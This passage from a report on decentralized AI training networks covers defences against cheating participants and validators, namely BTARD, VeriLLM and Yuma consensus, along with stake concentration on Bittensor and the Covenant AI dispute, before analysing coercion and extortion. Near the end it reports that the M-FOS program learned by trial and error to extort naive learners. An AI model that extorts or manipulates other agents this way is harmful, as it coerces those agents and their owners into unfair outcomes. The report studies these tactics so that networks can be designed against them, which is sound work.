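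Retaliation against reporters matters in both kinds of network. Validators can detect bad work from the files without a complaint, but one participant's private threat against another may come to light only if the victim reports it. Victims will be less likely to do so if the offender can retaliate.

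## Who checks the accusers and the validators

A network that punishes cheats also gives participants a way to harm one another. A participant who gets a rival banned may inherit part of its rewards, and a judge can abuse its position even more easily. In CoordX World, the dishonest host upheld all 55 of its own false reports. Validators can also do harm by approving work they never looked at or by using a large stake to overrule everyone else.

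### Settling accusations by recomputation

Gorbunov and colleagues proposed an early defence against false accusations in 2022. Their protocol, BTARD, has no trusted server. It combines CenteredClip, which limits the effect of large updates, with random checks. A training step works like this:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each participant trains on, so anyone can repeat anyone else's calculation.
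2. Each participant computes its gradient and broadcasts hashes of it.
3. The participants divide the gradient into as many parts as there are participants. Each one combines a single part for the whole group, using CenteredClip.
4. A joint random draw decides who checks whom. The chosen validators repeat another participant's calculation instead of computing their own next gradient.
5. If a validator reports an error, all the others repeat the disputed calculation and compare it with the published hash. They ban the accused if the hash is wrong and the accuser if it is right.

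Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi for the last rule. A participant that makes a false accusation loses its place, so a group of attackers can slow down training this way only a limited number of times.

The draw must be impossible to predict or influence. Each participant picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are in, the participants reveal their numbers and combine them. For a draw among 16, they could add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 16, so 5, 12 and 9 would give 10. BTARD instead combines the numbers bit by bit. With either method, the result is random as long as one participant chose its number at random. The last participant to reveal could still work out the result early and refuse to continue if it dislikes it. BTARD bans anyone who does this and repeats the draw without them.

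An attacker has to publish its hashes before it knows whether anyone will check them. Suppose 7 of 16 participants are dishonest and the draw selects two participants for checking in each step. An attacker has a 2/16 chance of selection, and 9 of the other 15 participants are honest, so its checker is honest 60% of the time. If dishonest checkers always approve, then

chance of surviving k attacks = (1 − 2/16 × 0.6)^k = 0.925^k

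An attacker's chance of remaining undetected is about 50% after 9 attacks, 10% after 30 and 1% after 60. An attacker who attacks only once escapes detection 92.5% of the time, so BTARD relies on clipping to limit the damage from a single attack.

A participant could also cheat when combining its part of the gradient. CenteredClip makes this detectable, because if it runs until the result stops changing, the clipped differences between the updates and the result add up to zero. Take the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, with a clipping limit of 2. The correct result is 1.5, since the clipped differences are then −0.6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.4 and 2. If the participant combining the updates reports 3 instead, the clipped differences add up to −5.9.

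Real gradients are long lists of numbers, and sending them all to everyone would take too much bandwidth. So each participant projects its clipped difference onto a random direction and publishes the single resulting number. These numbers should also add up to zero. The direction is drawn only after the participant in charge has committed to its result. Accomplices can publish false numbers to hide the error, but those numbers won't match their gradients, so a random check can expose them.

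### Removing a rival at the price of one's own place

Some offences leave no proof. Suppose Ben sends Ana a file that does not match his published hash but treats everyone else correctly. The others can't tell whether Ben cheated or Ana is lying. BTARD lets Ana remove Ben from the run, but she has to leave too.

The rule protects an honest majority. If honest participants use it only against real offenders, every use removes at least one dishonest participant and at most one honest one. With b dishonest participants among n, the worst case changes their share from

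b/n to (b − 1)/(n − 2)

which is a decrease whenever b is less than half of n. If one of 7 attackers among 16 participants removes an honest participant, the attackers' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%. If attackers are already in the majority, their share rises. With 9 of 16, it would go from 56.3% to 57.1%.

However, an honest majority may not be enough to keep the run going. If all 7 attackers get themselves removed along with 7 honest participants, only two participants remain. A saboteur who only wants to stop the run might consider this a success, especially if new identities cost little.

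The argument also assumes that honest participants never appear to break the rules. BTARD treats failing to send data before a deadline as a violation. If the connection between two honest participants fails, one of them may remove both itself and the other. Under this rule, many of the 607 departures from the Pluralis-8B run could have removed a second honest machine from the network. Temporarily suspending both participants would be a better response to a missed deadline.

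### How BTARD performed

Gorbunov and colleagues first tested BTARD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Sixteen participants trained a classifier. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked in every step until the others banned them. The attacks included reversed gradients, wrong labels and small coordinated shifts. The dishonest participants never accused anyone when they served as validators.

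All the attackers were usually gone within 150 steps. With strict clipping and one check per step, the model recovered from every attack except one in which accomplices stayed within the normal variation between updates. Two checks per step solved this, but used one-eighth of the computing. The other defences in the comparison, including CenteredClip on its own, failed against most of the attacks. Strict clipping reduced accuracy by 0.6% when nobody attacked.

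The team then trained ALBERT-large, a small language model. In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were malicious, with 4 checks per step. BTARD banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. This is a strong result, though the team ran each of the two attacks at this scale only once.

Using BTARD in a large open run would be harder. It decides accusations by comparing hashes, so honest machines must get exactly the same numbers. In the 16-machine ALBERT tests, every machine had the same type of processor. With mixed hardware, an honest validator could get a different hash and accuse an honest participant, and the group might then ban whichever of them had the less common processor. Everyone also needs access to all the training text, which rules out private data.

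Accusations would be expensive too. In a Covenant-72B round with 24 participants, the 22 other than the accuser and the accused would have to repeat 20 minutes of training. At the earlier estimate of $17.50 per participant per round, one false accusation would waste about $385. A network could require the accuser to deposit at least that much, or let a referee find and repeat only the disputed step, as Verde does.

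### Why a validator may not bother to check

BTARD punishes a validator for accusing an innocent participant, but not for approving a guilty one. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore approve an accomplice's work without risk. A lazy validator can also approve bad work without risk.

In 2015, Luu, Teutsch and colleagues described the incentive to skip verification and called it the verifier's dilemma. In Ethereum, which they were studying, miners had to check one another's work without pay, and those who skipped the checks got a head start on the next block. A validator in a training network can similarly save computation by approving everything, and its verdicts will nearly always be correct if almost everyone is honest.

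One remedy is a bounty for finding errors. Suppose a check costs 1 and the bounty is 50. Checking then pays only if more than 2% of results are false. If validators check diligently, cheats give up, leaving no bounties to earn. Validators then stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Raising the bounty to 500 lowers the threshold to 0.2%, but no bounty lowers it to zero. With a large bounty, an owner could also profit by submitting a false result under one identity and exposing it under another. To prevent this, the bounty must be smaller than what the first identity loses.

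Planted errors reward validators for checking even if nobody cheats. If the organiser makes 2% of the results false and pays 50 for each one found, a validator earns an average of 1 per check, which covers the cost of checking. The organiser also learns how reliable the validators are, since one that examines only half of the results will miss about half of the planted errors. But the organiser has to keep the errors secret and make them look like real cheating. It must also keep false pseudo-gradients out of the model without revealing which ones they are.

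### VeriLLM's answer to lazy checking

Peer prediction rewards validators for agreeing with one another, so the network doesn't need to know the right answer. Simple approval votes don't work here, because lazy validators can all vote "correct" and agree perfectly. Validators have to report something they can't guess without doing the work.

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose such a system for networks that generate text. A random draw picks one worker to produce an answer and several validators to check it:

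1. Each validator runs the finished text through its part of the model and publishes a commitment to the resulting hidden state, a long list of numbers.
2. Only then does it receive the worker's numbers. It compares them with its own and commits to a verdict, which stays hidden so that others can't copy it.
3. Another draw selects positions in the list.
4. The validator reveals its verdict and its numbers at those positions, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the list it committed to.
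5. If most validators accept the answer, those whose numbers are close enough to the worker's share the reward, and the others lose stake. If most reject it, the network also requires at least 70% of the validators to have similar numbers before it accepts the rejection.

A worker who loses the vote can appeal to a larger committee, and as with BTARD's accusations, either side can be penalised. If the appeal succeeds, the validators who voted against the worker lose stake, and if it fails, the worker pays for the extra checks.

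Wang and colleagues calculate how well a simplified version with six validators would work. A validator passes if it belongs to a group of at least four with similar results. They assume that 80% of validators are honest, that an honest calculation is accurate 99% of the time, and that a guess comes close 1% of the time. An honest validator then passes at least 92.6% of the time and a dishonest one less than 12.5%.

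The difference of about 80 percentage points makes it easy to pay for honest work. If a check costs 1, a reward of 1.25 would make checking more profitable than guessing, even without fines. But this result depends heavily on most validators being honest. If only half are, the same formulas guarantee only that honest validators pass at least 49% of the time and dishonest ones at most 57%.

Someone with several identities on the same committee could also do the calculation once and submit it for all of them. Wang and colleagues concede that a fully colluding group can pass the statistical checks. Their system then falls back on a zero-knowledge proof, but only if at least one honest validator objects. They measured differences between processors for one language model but have not tested whether the payments keep real validators honest.

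Checking training takes more computation than checking generated text, but a network could follow the same order of steps as VeriLLM. A validator that repeats part of a participant's training could commit to its own result before seeing the participant's.

| Remedy | Why checking pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties | The validator earns money for real errors | Stops working when cheating becomes rare |
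| Planted errors | There are always some errors to find | Somebody has to be trusted to plant them and keep them secret |
| Peer prediction | A lazy validator can't guess the numbers that others compute | Fails if too many validators collude |

### How Yuma consensus combines scores

Gauntlet's validators give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and honest validators can disagree. Bittensor combines their scores with a rule called Yuma consensus. For each participant, the rule finds the stake-weighted median, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. It lowers any score above the median to the median, then averages the scores, weighted by stake. Bittensor pays participants in proportion to these averages.

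Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake. A and B each give Ana 60 points and Ben 40. C, which secretly owns Ben's machine, gives Ana 0 and Ben 100. Ben's median is 40, so the rule cuts C's score for Ben from 100 to 40. Ana's stake-weighted average is 0.75 × 60 = 45 and Ben's is 40, which gives Ana 53% of the rewards and Ben 47%.

| | Ana's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
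| All validators honest | 60% | 40% |
| C cheats with 25% of the stake, no limit on scores | 45% | 55% |
| C cheats with 25% of the stake, Yuma consensus | 53% | 47% |
| C cheats with 60% of the stake, Yuma consensus | 0% | 100% |

The rule removes only about half of C's gain because it lowers scores that are too high but doesn't raise those that are too low, so C's score of zero still hurts Ana. Once C holds most of the stake, its scores become the median and the honest validators can't help Ana at all.

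### Copying other validators' scores

According to *Bittensor Protocol*, validators also earn more if their scores have stayed close to the stake-weighted median over time. This discourages favouritism like C's but encourages copying. A validator can read the published scores, calculate the median and submit it without testing anything. Its scores may be closer to the median than those of a validator that did the tests, because test results are noisy.

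Copying delays the network's response to changes in a participant's work. Suppose copiers hold 60% of the stake and repeat an old score of 60 for Ana. If honest validators discover that she now cheats and give her zero, her median stays at 60 and her average falls only to 36. If she improves and they give her 80, the rule cuts their score back to 60.

The usual remedy is to apply commit-reveal to the scores, so that a copier can see only old ones. This helps only if the scores change before they are revealed. If Ana deserves 60 both this week and next week, a validator can copy this week's score next week and still be right. Gauntlet's ratings build up gradually over many rounds, which makes old scores more useful to a copier. A longer delay gives scores more time to change, but participants then wait longer for the network to recognise their work. The network also has to penalise validators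 who never reveal their scores, or they could withhold any that turned out to be unpopular.

*Bittensor Protocol* suggests discouraging copying by tying validators' pay more closely to a measure called validator trust. But validator trust measures agreement with the median, which copiers achieve without effort, so this change could make copying more profitable. Planted tests would provide better evidence that validators are doing the work. For example, the organiser could submit a pseudo-gradient that it knows to be useless and see which validators notice.

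### How few holders control the stake

Yuma consensus protects against dishonest validators only while they hold less than half of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* measured how many parties it would take to reach that threshold, using 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens) on 64 subnets. The data run from March 2023 to February 2025.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together reach 51% of the stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated on average.

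The 90% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most wallets belonged to participants who do the work and may need little stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% in the median subnet. But one owner can have several wallets, so the number of people who would need to cooperate may be even smaller. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after the data end, so the figures may no longer hold, though large holders remain. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, an article based on a company announcement, reports that one firm, Yuma, has more than $200 million staked on the network.

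Bittensor is not unusual in this respect. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) studied a blockchain in which token holders lend their voting weight to validators. The number of validators fell from 1,397 to 775 during the study period, and the largest 4.9% to 10.3% of them together held enough stake to control the blockchain's decisions.

*Bittensor Protocol* proposes capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, so that a coalition would need more wallets to reach a majority. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets, so the cap depends on knowing who owns each wallet.

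### Where one party still decides

Spreading out the stake would not be enough, because several training systems give important tasks to a single party or a small trusted group.

| System | Who must be trusted | What it could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | The validator with the most stake | Leave honest participants out of the model | Other validators influence payments |
| INTELLECT-2 | The orchestrator | Remove workers by declaring them offline | The ledger records the removal |
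| SENTINEL | The verifiers | Flag honest workers until they are banned | The organiser chooses the verifiers |
| VeriLLM | The scheduler | Leave eligible machines out of the draw | Others can detect the omission and take its deposit |

Gauntlet's leading validator has more power than the payment rule suggests, because it supplies both the list of participants whose work enters the model and the saved versions of the model. If participants average files from a different set of participants, their models drift from the validator's and they may fail the synchronisation check. Other validators can outvote the leading validator on payments through Yuma consensus, but participants have no vote on its list. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say that later versions could decentralise it.

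VeriLLM shows how to limit a central party's freedom. Its scheduler draws validators using a secret key and publishes a proof that it followed the procedure, so it can't simply pick friendly ones. It also signs the data it passes on, so if it alters a worker's numbers, the signatures are evidence against it.

### The dispute over Covenant AI's subnets

Covenant AI's quarrel with Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, in April 2026 was also about the powers of a central party. Steeves and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, had worked together the year before, and both helped write the Gauntlet paper. Considerable money was at stake. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 subnets in March 2026 and gave each subnet's owner 18% of its newly issued tokens, splitting the rest equally between validators and the participants who did the work.

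The Block reported both sides' accounts:

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running |
| He took away Covenant's control of its community channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism and later restored the ability |
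| He shut down the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority | He did not know what this meant |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The two accounts of the payments may conflict less than they seem to. On Bittensor, selling a subnet's tokens reduces the subnet's share of new tokens. Steeves acknowledged that his sales had this effect but argued that he had used only the rights of an ordinary token holder. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income without special permission.

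Steeves did not answer Dare's broader charge that he controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades. The news site index.vn reports that Bittensor's governance documents describe a system, meant to be transitional, in which this group sits alongside a senate and consists of Opentensor Foundation employees with top-level permissions. Steeves listed the same foundation as his affiliation in the Gauntlet paper. This supports Dare's complaint that control of the network was not fully decentralised, though it does not show that Steeves gave the group orders.

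Covenant also faced complaints from users that it had left without warning its community. The price of Bittensor's token fell by 15% within two hours of the announcement. According to The Block, Dare said the company would continue its work outside Bittensor.

Steeves responded with a plan for "lock-based subnet ownership", in which control of a subnet would depend on how long its owner commits to keeping tokens locked. Investors would see well in advance that an owner had begun to unlock its tokens, and could sell or support another team. This would partly protect a subnet's users from a sudden departure like Covenant's. But it would not limit the group that approves upgrades, and it would make leaving slower for an owner who believes the network has treated it unfairly.

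## Coercion: what it is, how it shows and what can be done

Whether Jacob Steeves put improper pressure on Covenant AI depends partly on what counts as coercion.

### Threats, offers and baselines

In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener traces most of the modern debate to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who concentrated on threats and set direct force aside. Knocking a rival's computer off the internet is direct force, whereas telling the rival to leave the network or be knocked offline is a threat, which relies on the rival deciding to leave.

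Threats are hard to tell from offers because in both, the speaker says what they will do if the other person does something, and what will happen otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or a pharmaceutical company. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, meaning what would or should happen without the proposal. Someone who refuses the robber gets hurt, which is worse than walking home unharmed, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent is making an offer, because someone who turns it down goes without a holiday, as they would have anyway.

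Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick distinguished two baselines: what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he says. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, but that would mean an electricity company threatens every customer who would rather not pay the bill.

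Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book set the standard for later work, used a moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. The definition of coercion for training networks also uses a moral baseline, since it refers to what a participant is entitled to.

This matters because a network's own rules contain threats, such as "train properly or lose your deposit". Kiener describes philosophers who would call this coercion, just as they call a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" coercive but legitimate. A network that took their view and penalised all coercion would have to penalise itself for enforcing its rules. With a moral baseline, the threat is not coercive, because a cheat is not entitled to keep its deposit. But the network then has to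 define what participants are entitled to. For example, it could promise to score work by the published tests, give participants with equal scores an equal chance of selection, and take deposits only with proof of a listed offence.

Blackmail needs separate treatment because the threatened act can be legitimate. Suppose Ben discovers that Ana has cheated and demands money to keep quiet. He is allowed to report her, but some philosophers still count this as coercion because he ties reporting to an improper demand. A network has good reason to do the same, since otherwise anyone who caught a cheat could sell their silence without penalty.

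### Four cases

| Proposal | If the recipient refuses | Is it entitled to better? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A validator demands half of Ana's reward for a fair score | Her good work gets a low score | Yes | Coercion |
| A large participant will leave unless the network pays more | The network loses its computing | No, unless the participant promised to stay | Bargaining |
| Validators exclude anyone who also works for a rival network | Good work earns nothing | Yes, if the network is permissionless | Coercion |
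| A network offers low pay that participants may decline | They go without the job | No | Possibly exploitation |

The validator's demand is the clearest case of coercion, but only if it is judged against a moral baseline. If the validator has taken half of everyone's reward for years, a fair score in return for the usual cut would look like an offer when compared with what normally happens. Whether Ana meets Wertheimer's condition of having no reasonable choice depends on the rest of the network. If she can easily have her work rescored, the validator has only attempted to coerce her.

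A large participant that threatens to leave is bargaining, because nobody owes an open network more work. It is no longer just bargaining if it has promised to stay for a fixed period, or if it demands that the network ban a competitor in return for staying. Timing can also make its conduct unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) recounts John Locke's example of a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100. A participant exploits the network in the same way if it waits until the last day of a run, when nobody could replace it in time, and then triples its price.

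Whether a coalition may exclude people depends on what it has promised. A group of universities training its own model may choose its partners, but validators may not do so in a network that promises to pay anyone for good work. Even in such a network, silently excluding a competitor's helpers is discrimination, and it becomes coercion only once participants learn that they can get back in by dropping the competitor.

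Suppose a network pays a participant 9 for work that the network sells for 30, and the participant spends 8 on electricity and equipment. The participant gains 1 and is free to refuse. *Coercive Wage Offers* observes that if only threats can coerce, employers do not coerce workers by offering them jobs. The low pay may still be exploitative, because both sides can gain from a deal that divides the gains unfairly.

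David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it blocks better alternatives. In one example, an employer on an island offers a destitute person a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. A network would be in a similar position if it paid 9 and refused to release the deposits of participants who wanted to leave. Joel Feinberg went further, holding that an offer is coercive if refusing it would be unacceptable, even if the person making it did nothing to cause the situation. This could cover a participant with no other income, but it would be unworkable as a rule for a network, which would have to investigate participants' finances.

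Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use "exploitation" for both coerced and merely unfair dealings, but a penalty rule has to separate them. Assuming Steeves was free to sell his tokens and Covenant had no claim to his continued investment, the sales would be coercion only if he had tied them to an improper demand. Suspending payments that the rules promised would be much closer to the case of the validator. The Block reports that Steeves denies having done this.

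### Extortion in a repeated game

A participant can extort another without stating a demand. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, two participants in neighbouring stages of a pipeline can each work carefully (cooperate) or save computing at the other's expense (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

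When the same players meet again and again, cooperation can pay, because each can respond to what the other did. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can also force an unfair division. With these payoffs, an extortioner who chooses a factor χ (the Greek letter chi) can enforce

extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (victim's average − 1)

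whatever the victim does. The 1 is what both get from constant defection. With a factor of 3, the extortioner always gains three times as much above that level as the victim does.

*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives a factor-3 extortion strategy that depends only on the previous round. For each possible result, the extortioner calculates (own points − 1) − 3 × (victim's points − 1) and divides the answer by 26. It then adds this to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected, to get its chance of cooperating in the next round.

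| Last round | Calculation | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

This works because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. In the long run, the adjustments must average zero, so the calculation in the middle column must too, which is the relation the extortioner wants.

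The victim can influence only the size of both scores:

| The victim cooperates | Victim's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| In half of the rounds, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim that simply adjusts its behaviour towards higher payoffs will end up cooperating every time. It then gets 1.91 a round while the extortioner gets 3.73, although fair cooperation would have given each of them 3. Whether this is coercion again depends on the baseline. Compared with constant defection, the victim gains 0.91 a round, so the extortioner is only bargaining hard. If the victim is entitled to fair cooperation, it loses 1.09 a round to an implicit threat and is being coerced.

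The victim can refuse by playing tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move and keeps the two players' average scores equal in the long run. The only equal scores that fit the extortioner's relation are 1 and 1, so both players end up averaging 1. That is 0.91 a round less for the victim than giving in, and 2.73 less for the extortioner. An extortioner who notices this should switch to fair play if it believes the victim will keep refusing. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found tit for tat an efficient defence when players take turns instead of moving at the same time. *Outlearning extortioners* makes a similar case for "unbending" strategies, which can push an extortioner towards fairness.

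Extortion also does badly when it is common, because two extortioners who meet each get a payoff of only 1. According to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013), extortioners fail in all but very small evolving populations, and more generous strategies replace them.

Experiments with people gave mixed results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier study by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated with extortionate programs only half as often as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned more. In the 2015 paper's own experiments, the extortionate programs earned more. The published version, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, adds that this happened when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps people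 see little point in punishing a program to change its behaviour. Automated participants in a training network may give in to extortion just as readily, unless their owners program them to refuse.

### Software that learns to extort

Press and Dyson found their strategies mathematically. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built a program, M-FOS, that discovered extortion by trial and error. Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another player learns. An earlier method, LOLA, did this by predicting the opponent's next learning step, but it needed the opponent's learning rule and could look only a few steps ahead.

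M-FOS treats the whole learning process as one larger game:

1. The two players play an episode of the ordinary game.
2. The opponent updates its strategy in its usual way.
3. M-FOS looks at both players' latest strategies and chooses a new one for itself.
4. After 100 such updates, M-FOS adds up its points from every episode and adjusts its way of choosing strategies to earn more next time.

M-FOS can therefore accept a loss now if it makes the opponent easier to exploit later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner reliably cooperated, then switched between extortion and plain defection. It also exploited LOLA. But when two copies of M-FOS trained together, they ended up cooperating.

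Lu and colleagues also tested the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a three-by-three grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour, so the players average zero if both take every coin they can. M-FOS led a naive learner towards cooperation in this game. Shaping is therefore not harmful in itself, and a rule against influencing how others learn would forbid some useful behaviour.

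*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduced a successor called Shaper, which scored about 22.4 against naive learners in a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 15.5 for M-FOS. The learners also did better against Shaper than against M-FOS. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applied opponent shaping to agents built on language models.

These are all two-player games, which fit some parts of a training network much better than others. In a run like Covenant-72B, a participant who does poor work harms everyone a little, cannot single anyone out, and may face a different group in the next round. The closest match to a two-player game is a validator scoring the same participant for weeks. If the participant's software automatically changes its settings whenever its score falls, the validator can shape its behaviour much as M-FOS shapes that of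 a naive learner. No experiment described here has tested this in a real network.

Owners may also let AI agents bargain for them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to ignore bluffs and trivial threats but always give in to highly effective ones. Such an agent would pay the corrupt validator, and anyone who knew its instructions would have a reason to threaten it. A surrogate goal is meant to make such threats less harmful. The agent treats something its owner does not mind losing as if it were valuable, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. If they do, carrying out the threat does less damage, but the agent may still pay.

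### Threats and bribes on blockchains

Blockchain researchers have studied this kind of pressure for over a decade. On blockchains such as Bitcoin, miners add the blocks. In feather forking, which Andrew Miller described in 2013, a miner with a minority of the computing power announces that it will try to replace any block containing a certain transaction. Suppose the miner has 20% of the power and gives up as soon as someone else extends the block. It must then find two blocks in a row before the others find one, which has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of happening. Another miner who includes the transaction therefore risks losing the block's reward. If that reward is 100, the miner should include the transaction only if its fee is above about 4.2. Most fees are far lower, so a miner with 20% of the power may be able to keep a transaction out.

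If everyone complies, the miner never has to carry out the threat, and the ledger shows only that nobody included the transaction. A validator in a training network could make the same kind of threat. On Bittensor, a validator with 25% of the stake can cut a participant's average score by about a quarter by giving that participant a zero. It could threaten to do this to anyone who exchanges work with Ana, and participants who value her work at less than a quarter of their pay would stop exchanging work with her.

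Bribes can cost as little as threats. In 2015, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described an attack on systems that pay people for voting with the majority. Suppose the system pays 10 for a majority vote, and a briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for a false result if that result loses.

| | Most others vote honestly | Most others vote for the false result |
|---|---|---|
| An honest vote earns | 10 | 0 |
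| A false vote earns, without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
| A false vote earns, with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

With the bribe, voting falsely pays more whatever the others do. If every voter reasons this way, the false result wins and the briber pays nothing. Bittensor also pays validators partly for agreeing, although its scores are more complicated than a yes-or-no vote. The bribe does not coerce the voters, since they can refuse it and be no worse off than the rules allow, but the participant whose honest work they reject is a victim.

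Such a bribe works only if voters believe the promise. On a blockchain, the briber can lock the money in a program that pays automatically, and could make a threat credible in the same way. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) examines such tools as a way to help AI agents cooperate, and predicts that agents will compete to commit first so that the others have to adapt.

Some attackers accept a loss to cause others a larger one. The griefing factor is the victims' loss divided by the attacker's. When a victim refuses the factor-3 extortioner, the extortioner loses three times as much as the victim, so a high griefing factor can also help a defender. BTARD's rule of removing both participants has a factor of 1 if their places are equally valuable.

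Buterin used the term "discouragement attack" in 2018 for harming other participants so that they leave. Suppose 20 machines share 1,200 points a round, so each earns 60, and running a machine costs 45. The owner of five machines launches an attack that loses it 100 points a round and loses the other 15 machines 300 in total, a griefing factor of 3. Those 15 now earn 40 each, less than their running costs. If five of them leave after ten rounds and the attack stops, the remaining 15 machines earn 80 each. The attacker has lost 1,000 points but now makes 100 more per round than before the attack, so it recovers the loss after another ten rounds. Newcomers drawn by the higher pay could reduce this gain, so the attack works best where joining is slow or expensive.

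This becomes coercion only if the attacker makes a demand, such as money in return for stopping. A threat may be enough, even without an attack.

### What a network can prove

Suppose a validator has threatened Ana with low scores unless she pays.

| What happened | What the contribution record shows |
|---|---|
| Ana paid | Fair scores, and perhaps a payment |
| Ana refused, and the validator carried out the threat | Low scores that others can't reproduce |
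| Ana refused, and the validator backed down | Fair scores |
| There was no threat, but the validator's software was faulty | Low scores that others can't reproduce |

A network's rule against coercion should cover attempts as well as successes, because successful coercion leaves the least evidence in the record. Most theorists, according to Kiener, think that coercion has to succeed to count as coercion, but a network that adopted this view would punish only the successful cases.

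Unequal treatment is easier to prove than threats. If an honest validator is equally likely to score a participant above or below the other validators' median, it has a 1 in 256 chance of scoring Ana below the median eight times in a row. A network with 10 validators and 24 participants has 240 validator-participant pairs, so about one pair would show this pattern by chance even if every validator were honest. Twenty low scores in a row, which take about seven hours at Covenant-72B's pace, would happen by chance in about one in 4,400 such networks. Other validators could then retest Ana's files, if the network kept them. But even a reproducible bias may come from a software fault or an unusual test sample.

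Anyone can fake a screenshot of a private chat. Regular payments from participants to a validator's wallet look suspicious, but a rival could send them to frame the validator. A signed message containing the threat would be much stronger evidence, so a careful extortioner won't sign one.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* distinguishes accounts that focus on how a victim's situation changes from those that focus on the coercer. For a network, it is more practical to start with the coercer's powers, because anyone can check in advance whether a single validator could ruin a participant, while nobody can read every private message.

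### Making threats less profitable

No deployed training network appears to have a tested rule against coercion. CoordX World comes closest to a test, but intimidation there was a command that its software recorded, so reports of it were far easier to prove than reports of a private threat would be.

A simple calculation helps to compare the possible remedies. A participant who cares only about money will pay an extortioner at most

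largest payment = income if treated fairly − income after refusing

Suppose fair treatment is worth 100 a round.

| Protection | Average income after refusing | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| None, and one validator decides everything | 0 | 100 |
| A random draw gives this validator one round in ten | 90 | 10 |
| Another network pays 80, and moving is free | 80 | 20 |
| An appeal costs 5 and succeeds 90% of the time | 85 | 15 |
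| Random draw and appeal together | 98.5 | 1.5 |

Assigning validators at random is probably the best first measure, because it also helps against favouritism and does not require anyone to prove a threat. It works only if the selection is fair and the extortioner does not own many of the validators. Where stake is as concentrated as on Bittensor, several of the validators assigned to a victim might belong to the same owner under different names.

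Hidden votes make bribery harder, since a briber won't want to pay for a vote it can't verify. Commit-reveal is too weak because the votes eventually become public, and a voter can prove its vote even earlier by showing the briber the secret number used to hide it. Stronger systems let voters secretly change their votes, so any proof they gave the briber may be out of date. But when scores are hidden, nobody can prove that a validator discriminated against a contributor. A network could let a trusted panel inspect the scores, though someone would then need to monitor the panel.

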